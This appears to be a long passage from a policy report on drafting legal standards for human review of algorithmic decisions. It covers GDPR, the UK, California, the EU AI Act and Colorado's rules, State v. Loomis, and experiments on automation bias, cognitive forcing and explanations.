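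Aziz Huq, a legal scholar, doubts that the law should create a general right to a human decision, and there are several reasons to share his doubts. Many decisions require no judgment, such as working out a pension from a record of contributions, and making caseworkers handle them leaves less time for people like the claimant with the dying father. A human may also decide without considering the person individually. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, usually decided without having spoken to the defendant. People also treat like cases differently, so a claimant assigned to a harsh caseworker can also complain of unfairness.

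A drafter can accept both positions by confining the right to decisions that need moral judgment, because Binns's argument concerns those decisions and Huq's doubt is about a right that covers everything. The harder disagreement is over what would satisfy the right. Crootof and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that a human's involvement is itself a sign of respect from the weaker claim that the human matters because she listens, considers the circumstances and lets people contest the decision.

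The weaker claim is easier to defend. A clerk who can only repeat that the computer won't allow anything else shows a claimant little respect. The weaker claim also gives a drafter more choice, since a hearing after the decision may be enough if the decision has not yet taken effect. Under either claim, the law is inadequate if the official who hears about the claimant's father has no power to excuse her missed appointments.

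### Who has to show that the human helps

Green wants the agency to justify an algorithm before using it in a high-stakes decision. He calls this institutional oversight, and it has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a public justification. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line" by being so unjust that greater accuracy or better review could not make it acceptable. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By trustworthy he means that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on this task and is open to inspection, with a higher standard where mistakes do more harm.

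| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, mainly or alone, with the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, mainly or alone, with the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

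If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that this improves decisions. Green proposes starting with laboratory experiments with lay people, which are quick and cheap, then running experiments with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring after the tool is introduced. In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a public report and an open meeting precede the city council's decision on whether a department may use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

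The proposal puts the burden on the people who choose the software, before it harms anyone. But some evidence can only come from using the software. In a field trial with real families, children had fewer injuries when child welfare workers saw a risk score, and no laboratory test could have shown this. A legislature that adopts Green's approach should let an agency run a limited randomised trial once the laboratory results are good enough.

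Officials who decide without an algorithm don't face the same burden, although their mistakes do as much harm. In three of the four cases, Green's default is for people to decide, mainly or alone, which protects the public only if those people decide reasonably well. Public approval can't replace evidence about how a tool treats each group, because voters may gladly approve one that mostly wrongs people they dislike.

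Walter makes a narrower proposal, written for the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. He would require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest test compares outcomes under human oversight with those the algorithm would have produced alone. If the human fails to prevent harm or adds new bias, the law should limit or prohibit the oversight. In The Parliament Magazine, he adds that the tests should be randomised trials, and that nobody should introduce a system in its current form if it has biases that human oversight can't prevent. Together, these proposals would remove the human where the algorithm does well enough alone, and would stop the algorithm where neither the human nor the software prevents the harm.

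Green says explicitly that he would not abandon human oversight altogether, though Walter counts him among the researchers who would. Both want evidence that oversight works. They differ more over what should happen when that evidence is missing. Green would usually leave the decision to people and not use the algorithm, whereas Walter asks whether the human is making the algorithm's results worse.

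Walter's test suits a human whose purpose is to catch errors or bias. A judge at a sentencing hearing has other purposes as well, including hearing the defendant and giving reasons for the sentence. A court that applied the test to the judge might overlook these purposes and conclude that the judge should be removed because software predicts reoffending better. To assess whether the judge serves them, an evaluator would have to ask whether defendants could speak, whether the judge responded to what they said, and whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

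### What *State v. Loomis* left to the judge

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on human discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. The court was concerned that the scores might contain errors and biases, and that relying on them might deny defendants due process. To address errors and biases, it required a list of cautions with each score and noted that judges were free to disagree with the score. To protect due process, it held that a score could inform parts of a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

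Green argues that this reasoning is self-defeating, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no point in using one that may only accompany sentences judges would have passed anyway. He also objects that the court praised the scores as reliable, warned that they might be wrong, and left judges to work out what to do. He says that if the court would not have accepted COMPAS without a judge, it needed evidence that judges correct COMPAS's faults.

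A court does not contradict itself if it upholds one sentence because the score made no difference to it, since this doesn't imply that scores must never make a difference. A psychiatrist's report can also make the difference in a close case without determining sentences in general. Another reply, from Crootof and colleagues, is that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, there might be reason to keep judges central because a human judge is valuable for a defendant's dignity and for justifying the sentence. A defendant can try to persuade a judge. A judge may also have legitimate aims that the score ignores, as Virginia's judges apparently did when they were lenient with young offenders.

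This is a strong argument for having a judge, but it doesn't show that the judge should see the score, because a judge without COMPAS can also listen and give reasons. The evidence Green demands is therefore still needed, and the finding about Loomis's own sentence shows why. A judge may sincerely believe that a score made no difference and be wrong, as the clinicians in the knee study were about their AI. A court that relies on discretion as a safeguard should ask for a comparison of sentences with and without the score.

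### Four choices

A drafter can require a human, offer review on request, rely on other safeguards, or forbid the algorithm's use. The drafter can choose among these options by answering five questions in order.

1. Would the use still be wrong if the algorithm made no mistakes and the reviewer did her job perfectly? If so, forbid it. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. A human check might prevent some false arrests, but it would do little for people who object to the police being able to track them at all. No test of accuracy can settle that objection, so the legislature has to decide it openly.

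2. Is the algorithm reliable enough for this decision, and for each group of people it affects? If not, forbid its use until someone improves it, unless a test with the staff who will do the reviewing shows that they catch enough of its errors. Michigan's fraud program would have failed here.

3. Does the decision depend on circumstances or values that no rule could list in advance, or should the person have a hearing before it takes effect? If so, require a human who can change the result, even if this costs some accuracy. The legislature should state how much it is prepared to lose, since otherwise an agency will make that choice for it.

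4. If the human's purpose is to catch errors or correct bias, does a test show that final decisions are better with her than without her? If so, require her. A reviewer is more likely to pass if she has relevant information that the algorithm lacks, such as the caller's account of an injured child. If she fails, her signature adds delay and gives the public false comfort.

5. Would people notice a mistake, and could the agency correct it before it did serious harm? If so, offer review on request, and keep paying the claimant until the reviewer has decided. If not, rely on other safeguards. A job applicant who never learns that software ranked her last won't ask for a review, so audits of error rates for each group would protect her better. The law could also set performance standards, make organisations disclose their reasons, and make them pay for the harm their mistakes cause.

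## Writing the legal standard for human involvement

A drafter who requires human involvement must define what counts as involvement, and existing laws use such definitions differently. Under EU data protection law and California's regulations, the restrictions on automated decisions do not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to claim that their staff exercise independent judgment. The duties in the EU's AI Act, which include human oversight, apply whatever the human does. Colorado's Act covers decisions that people make with an algorithm's help, unless the organisation can show that the algorithm had almost no influence on the decision.

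| Text | Status in December 2026 | The human's part | What must be true of people for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since May 2018 | Enough involvement that the decision is not "solely" automated | People who can change a wrong result will do so |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Understand the system, stay aware of automation bias, override when necessary | People who know about the bias can resist it |
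| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | New rules on automated decisions apply since February 2026 | "Meaningful" involvement | Organisations can tell real involvement from token involvement |
| California's regulations | Compliance due on 1 January 2027 | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, have authority to change the decision | People who look at other information judge independently |
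| Colorado's 2026 Act and rules | Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order blocks enforcement | Review the case well enough to show that the output hardly mattered | Seeing advice usually influences people, and records can show when it didn't |

### "Solely" automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so a drafter should check the current text before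 copying it.

Article 22 doesn't define "solely". In guidelines revised in February 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, for instance by having someone routinely apply automated profiles without actually influencing the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

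In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the flags, but the court found too little evidence that their part was more than symbolic. Uber had not shown, for example, what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

The guidelines deal well with an employee who routinely clicks "confirm". They are less clear about a caseworker who has the power to reject a fraud flag, opens the file, and follows the flag because it has made her see the payslips differently. She has considered the case, so most lawyers would probably call her involvement meaningful. But the experiments on pilots and doctors suggest that people like her will let through a good share of the errors the law expects them to catch.

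In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some organisations that only supply advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for details of how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank wouldn't be able to.

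This ruling makes the law depend on how people respond to a score, which is better than checking whether a bank employee signed the refusal. But strong reliance is hard to establish. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases, but a bank may have refused many of the same applicants without the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants and would have refused 90 of them based on their bank statements alone. Another refuses 60 and would have refused 20 without the score. The score added 8 refusals at the first bank and 40 at the second, even though the first bank's higher refusal rate makes it look more dependent on the score.

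SCHUFA's legal duties also depend on how each lender's staff use its scores, which SCHUFA can't see. A drafter who adopts the "draws strongly" test should therefore require lenders to tell the agency how they use the score, and should define strong reliance by the score's effect on decisions.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK and the Netherlands

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must inform people about significant decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK has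 shifted from restricting these decisions towards offering review afterwards, which helps only people who realise that something went wrong.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Human involvement isn't meaningful if people simply apply the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate. The ICO first issued its guidance on the new provisions as a draft for consultation, so anyone quoting it should check whether they have the final version. The Act prevails over the guidance.

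When the ICO looked at recruitment, most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, mainly because they thought they had meaningful human involvement. The evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. This is to be expected, since people in the research were poor judges of their own reliance on a machine. A standard that employers apply to themselves will probably miss many of the cases it is meant to cover.

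The Dutch data protection authority asked for comments on more detailed guidance in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The document doesn't address whether an organisation should use an algorithm for a particular process. It acknowledges that human decision-making isn't always better or more transparent. But the more a responsible decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition, the less suitable an algorithm may be. A drafter can take this as a warning that good review conditions don't make every use of an algorithm acceptable.

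### California's three conditions

California's regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business stays outside them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. *Algorithmic Bosses* (2026), a set of conference slides from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, lists the same elements for "meaningful" review and adds that rubber-stamping does not count.

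These conditions are easier to check than whether a reviewer's involvement is "meaningful", but a reviewer could satisfy them and still follow biased recommendations, much as the participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment did. An employer whose recruiters did the same could argue that the regulations didn't cover its tool. Applicants would then lose the notice and other rights the regulations provide, even though the tool had changed who got the job.

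In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan calls the thresholds in California and Colorado vastly different, although the two states' rules start on the same day. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that Colorado has no general exception for human review, so an employer can have someone check every output and still owe applicants all the Act's protections. The firm adds that an output will matter to most decisions in practice, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool. Green made much the same point about the risk score in *Loomis*.

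### Oversight duties in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
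- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

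Dividing the duties makes sense because the provider controls the interface and the deployer controls the caseload. But it can leave neither responsible for preventing automation bias. The provider could warn about the bias in its instructions, and the deployer could pass those instructions to staff while assigning them 200 files a day. Both could then claim to have met their duties. A drafter who wants staff to do more than be aware of the bias should require the deployer to show that they catch errors under their usual workload.

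The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Separate verification matters because shared monitoring didn't reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator. Two officers who judge the images without knowing each other's answers might do better, but both would still know that the software had suggested a match. The waiver covers the sort of policing in which Fussey and Murray saw officers stop more wrong people than right ones.

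### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The act covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare and some essential services. Organisations have duties if an algorithm's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor in the outcome.

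The Act has important gaps. It doesn't cover fraud prevention, and the Department considers that it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A benefits caseworker using a fraud score would therefore fall outside it on both grounds. The Act also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for a human, although a summary that omits a candidate's best work could influence a manager as much as a low score.

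The Department had to decide how anyone could prove that a tool's output influenced a decision. In August 2026, it asked the public to choose between two standards. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes the one with the lower threshold for coverage. Under that standard, the state would presume influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it (or it screened what she saw), and the decision matched it. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the other standard would make it easier for businesses to show that their tools fell outside the Act. The October draft kept the presumption.

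The Department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a recruitment newsletter article, quotes the adopted wording. The state presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can influence a decision: the decision-maker reviews its output, the tool filters or organises the information she considers, or the tool decides without meaningful human involvement. Neither account mentions a matching outcome as a condition, so the Department seems to have dropped that condition.

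| | August draft, lower threshold | October draft | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker sees the output, or it screens what she sees | Required | Required | Required |
| Decision matches the output | Required | Required | Apparently not required |
| Evidence against influence | She recorded her own judgment before seeing the output, or never saw it | She analysed substantial primary evidence herself, had expertise and authority, or reached a different result | She analysed substantial other information herself, had enough time, expertise and authority, or reached a different result |

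In one example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The state presumes that the score influenced her because she saw it while deciding. Her employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of her review, but it couldn't if she had simply hired the top name on a ranked list. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns that saying a human made the final decision does not by itself rebut the presumption.

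### Whether the presumption fits the evidence

The presumption has good support. In the knee scan study, AI advice misled clinicians who later denied that it had. Judges in Kentucky became more lenient when a recommendation accompanied a risk level they already had. People often can't tell how much advice has affected them, so it's reasonable to make the organisation prove that a score had no real effect. The organisation also holds the records, while a rejected applicant may not know that a score existed.

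Dropping the match between advice and outcome was probably right as well. A manager who sees a ranked list of 40 applicants might reject the first name and hire the second. Her choice departs from the top recommendation, but the ranking may be the only reason she never considered the person in 30th place. A score can also change how much risk an official will accept, as Green and Chen found, even when she doesn't follow it. A match is weak evidence of influence too, since in the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, 700 of the 900 matching decisions would have been the same without the advice.

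The evidence that can rebut the presumption is less convincing, because it can show that the manager worked carefully, but careful people are influenced too. The knee clinicians examined every scan themselves and had the expertise and authority to disagree with the AI. Their diagnoses with the AI still differed from their diagnoses without it in about 13% of readings. Some of those differences came from reading the same scan twice, but the gain in accuracy shows that the AI also affected their diagnoses. A company with a similar record could produce most of the evidence on Colorado's list and argue that the advice was a trivial factor.

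The legislature may have written the list mainly to encourage employers to have someone consider each applicant properly, and the prospect of escaping the Act is a sensible incentive to do so. But the statutory test is whether the output affected the result, and an applicant whose employer succeeds in rebuttal loses her right to an explanation and a second review. A drafter who wants careful review should reward it openly, for instance with lighter paperwork, and keep the applicant's rights in place.

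If the drafter wants to test whether the score influenced the manager's decision, the August draft listed better evidence, a judgment that she recorded before seeing the score. That judgment can be compared with her final decision. Mondaq's account of the October draft and Staney's account of the adopted rules don't list this evidence. An employer could also have other managers assess a sample of the same candidates without seeing the scores. If they chose almost the same people, the score probably didn't matter much.

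Businesses objected to the presumption for other reasons. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the Department in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard, and complained that the Department had published no estimate of compliance costs. Staney, who is more sympathetic to the rules, notes that employers bought these tools so that recruiters could get through candidates faster. Employers now need evidence that recruiters took enough time.

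### Colorado's second review

An applicant who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for meaningful human review where it is "commercially reasonable". According to the business magazine ColoradoBiz, the Act requires a reviewer who is trained, has authority to approve, change or override the decision, and considers the relevant evidence rather than simply defaulting to the algorithm's output.

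In its August draft, the Department proposed that, where feasible, the reviewer should be independent of the original decision-maker and not a subordinate, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The October draft required reviewers to understand the subject matter and consider the person's individual circumstances. It also protected them from retaliation and from pressure to reach a particular result. Under the adopted rules, according to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review. The company must explain the algorithm's role within 30 days of a rejection, confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

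Banning AI assistance stops a second algorithm from influencing the reviewer, but the first algorithm's score may still be in the file. Telling the reviewer not to default to that score does little to reduce its influence. The ban is more useful if the reviewer also receives new information, such as the applicant's account of a gap in her employment. Without new information, the reviewer might well repeat the first manager's mistake.

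A company can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable, but it must support the refusal with specific evidence (National Law Review, 2026). The relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost and whether qualified staff are available. The October draft presumed that review was reasonable where a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as food or shelter. A company could rebut this presumption by showing that review could not change the outcome. That exception seems risky, because a company often can't know whether review could change the outcome until someone has heard the person's side.

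### Why Colorado can't yet enforce its rules

The adopted rules are not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General must first issue a formal opinion, and the state must then file and publish the rules. They become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also blocks enforcement. xAI challenged the 2024 law, and in April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of the company and the Attorney General. According to National Law Review, many of xAI's original claims are moot because the new Act dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination that the lawsuit mainly challenged. But xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, or until 17 December if the period runs from 19 November. The Attorney General can't enforce the Act until 14 days after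 the court rules on that request. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may not file the request.

The Act can therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 while nobody can enforce it. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under it, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. His office has also said that it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and leaves unclear which violations would qualify. Colorado's text is worth studying for drafters elsewhere, but there is no evidence yet of how companies or courts will respond to it.

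### What research says about the usual conditions

Four conditions recur in these texts, though not all of them appear in each one.

| Condition | GDPR guidelines | AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding | Competence | Understanding of the system, competence and training | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Subject expertise and training |
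| Independent look at the evidence | Considers all relevant data | Not stated separately | Analyses other relevant information | Analyses substantial other information |
| Awareness of automation bias | No | Yes | No | Only a duty not to default to the output |

Reviewers need the authority to change a decision in order to correct it, but the research gives no reason to think that authority is enough. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had wide authority, and about nine in ten did worse with it than the tool would have done. Reviewers may also have authority under the rules but not in practice, as in the Polish job centres where some managers prohibited changes. A drafter should therefore grant the power to override and also forbid penalties for reasonable overrides. Requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't necessarily prevent reviewers from correcting errors, since Allegheny's screeners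 departed from faulty scores even when they needed approval.

The evidence that understanding helps a reviewer varies with what she understands. Knowledge of the subject helps. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. The evidence is weaker for general knowledge of the algorithm. The clinicians in the knee study were all briefed on their AI, and it still misled them in some cases, but without an unbriefed group the study can't show whether the briefing helped. Explanations of individual outputs can make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. It would probably be more useful to require that a reviewer know which facts the algorithm leaves out, because she can contribute those facts.

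The research best supports requiring reviewers to examine the evidence independently, provided that the evidence can reveal a mistake. Allegheny's screeners and the knee clinicians had such evidence. The bail judges also had information beyond the score, but most gave weight to the wrong parts of that information. "Other relevant information" is therefore too loose a phrase for a statute. A clause on benefits could name the payslips, the employer's records and the claimant's statement. It should also specify what the reviewer must do when these conflict with the score.

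Awareness of automation bias has the weakest support. Skitka's students and the knee clinicians followed wrong advice despite warnings that it could be wrong, and a warning may also lead people to reject more good advice. Signals about the reliability of each recommendation improved doctors' scores in one trial, but they gave specific information about a case rather than general awareness of a bias. The AI Act's duty takes little effort to meet and is unlikely to do much harm, but a drafter shouldn't count it as a safeguard unless a test shows that it improves decisions.

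### One clause written in three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to protect claimants from wrong fraud flags. The simplest technique is to impose a duty to have a human:

> A caseworker must decide whether to stop a payment that software has flagged.

A rule that requires a caseworker to sign off on each automated decision is easy to understand and enforce, because an inspector only has to find a caseworker's name on each decision. But the agency complies even if the caseworker confirms every flag the algorithm raises without opening a file.

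The drafter could instead list conditions:

> Before stopping a payment that software has flagged, a caseworker must read the claimant's payslips and any statement from the claimant, and must record the facts that support the decision. The caseworker may continue the payment without a supervisor's approval.

Under this standard, the agency must give the reviewer access to the evidence and the power to act on it. A claimant can challenge a decision on the ground that nobody read her payslips. But the agency meets the standard even if the review doesn't lead to better decisions.

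The remaining technique is to require a result:

> For every 1,000 flags, the agency may wrongly stop no more than 20 payments and wrongly continue no more than 50.

The earlier payslip example shows how differently these clauses work. A payslip appeared to contradict the flag in 80% of wrongly flagged files and 10% of correctly flagged ones. The table applies those rates to an old program that gets 300 of 1,000 flags wrong and a new one that gets 10 wrong.

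| What caseworkers do | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every flag | 300 payments wrongly stopped, 0 wrongly continued | 10 wrongly stopped, 0 wrongly continued |
| Read the payslips and override whenever they contradict the flag | 60 wrongly stopped, 70 wrongly continued | 2 wrongly stopped, 99 wrongly continued |

All four offices satisfy the duty to have a human, but only the two in the bottom row satisfy the list of conditions. Meeting those conditions more than halves the errors with the old program but raises them from 10 to 101 with the new one. Only the office that uses the new program and confirms every flag meets both limits in the required result, and it fails the list of conditions.

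The agency could satisfy the second and third clauses by having caseworkers telephone the employer whenever a payslip contradicts the flag. With the new program, caseworkers would make 107 calls for every 1,000 flags. If the employers' answers always settled the matter, two payments would be wrongly stopped and none wrongly continued. With the old program, 310 calls would still leave 60 payments wrongly stopped, so the agency would need to investigate more files or replace the software. A standard that requires a result leaves this choice to the agency, which probably knows more about its costs than the legislature does.

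The legislature needs separate limits on wrongly stopped payments and missed frauds. If it had limited only wrongly stopped payments, the agency could comply by never stopping any. A single limit on total errors would let the agency wrongly stop more payments as long as it missed fewer frauds. The limits should also apply to each group of claimants separately. A small office with 50 flags a year would break the limit on wrongly stopped payments with its second mistake, which could easily be bad luck.

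Requiring a result also does little for the individual. If the agency wrongly stops 15 payments in 1,000, it has complied, and none of those 15 people has a claim under the clause, so they still need an appeal. Requiring a result is also unsuitable where nobody can establish the right answer, such as the proper length of a prison sentence. There the drafter has to rely mainly on conditions, such as letting the defendant speak and requiring the judge to answer what they said.

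For the fraud flags, the drafter could combine the techniques:

> Before stopping a payment that software has flagged, a caseworker must consider the claimant's payslips and statement. The caseworker may continue the payment without approval. If the evidence conflicts with the flag, the caseworker must make further enquiries. The agency must stop using the flags if it exceeds either error limit, overall or for any group that the regulations name. A claimant may appeal whether or not the agency meets the limits.

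A legislature could add a presumption like Colorado's, so that the agency has to prove compliance and the claimant doesn't have to prove a violation. If the log shows that a caseworker stopped the payment 40 seconds after seeing the flag, the agency would have to prove that she considered the payslips.

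## Designing what the reviewer sees and in what order

An agency that has to prove its caseworkers consider the payslips will probably start with the screen they work on. Suppose a caseworker opens a flagged claim and sees a red "HIGH RISK" label. Below it are a score of 87, a paragraph of reasons from a language model and a button marked "Stop payment". She can accept the flag in a second, but the payslips that might contradict it are three clicks away.

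A rule could change any part of the reviewer's screen. Researchers have tested many of the obvious changes, mostly on online volunteers, and none has reliably improved decisions. Some help people reject wrong advice but also seem to make them reject correct advice, and others improve decisions on one task but worsen them on another.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to take it as their starting point and adjust too little. A screen can prevent this by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or making people think about a case at the moment they decide it. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

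Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants chose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

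The table converts the results for finding the right ingredient into correct answers per 100 questions. The figures for right advice follow by subtraction.

| What participants saw | AI wrong (25 questions) | AI right (75 questions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Advice and explanation immediately | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| A forcing design | 7 | 50 | 57 |

Correct answers more than tripled with forcing on questions where the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better there. But participants also seem to have rejected more of the AI's correct advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

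The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded judgment to a 30-second wait. But Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the advice after deciding alone. Recorded judgments would also give an agency the reviewers' initial answers, which it needs to measure reliance.

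The researchers also asked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. Agreement with wrong advice fell from 77% to 57% among participants above the median on this trait and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop could be chance. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly where the AI was wrong, from 2% to 11%. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is mixed.

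Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Participants who enjoyed mental effort gained at least as much from forcing as the others did, but liked it less. An agency that chooses software by asking staff which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that lets more errors through.

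Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 files adds 100 minutes to a working day. A caseworker in a hurry can also get around a requirement to record a judgment by typing "stop" in every file to reach the next screen.

### Explanations that persuade

People often ask for explanations hoping that a reviewer who sees a bad reason will reject the advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested this with AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each might correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some saw an explanation.

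On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence scored 89%. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, they scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks.

The averages don't show how the effect of explanations differed between right and wrong advice. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. In one review, a participant could stop at a highlighted positive sentence and miss the negative ending. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes themselves on that task and learned to rely on it less.

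The law school questions are the most relevant to language models. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, keeping the tone the same and the arguments about equally concise. Participants who read a competent argument for a wrong answer did worse than those who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence. A language model can write a competent argument for stopping almost any claimant's payment, even one who has done nothing wrong. The doctors in Pakistan followed wrong recommendations from ChatGPT, but that trial had no version without the written reasoning, so we can't separate the effect of the prose from that of the diagnosis.

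Bad explanations can mislead clinicians too. The EDPS reports that 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for hypothetical patients became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-understand explanation.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can be easy to read but still hard to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. People may reasonably skip the check in that case, but they will probably check more if the explanation makes checking much quicker.

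The researchers tested this with computer-generated mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw only the AI's answer and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but it is easy to follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. In later experiments, participants relied even less on wrong answers when routes were easier to check or when correct answers paid more. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to check because participants had to trace them on the maze.

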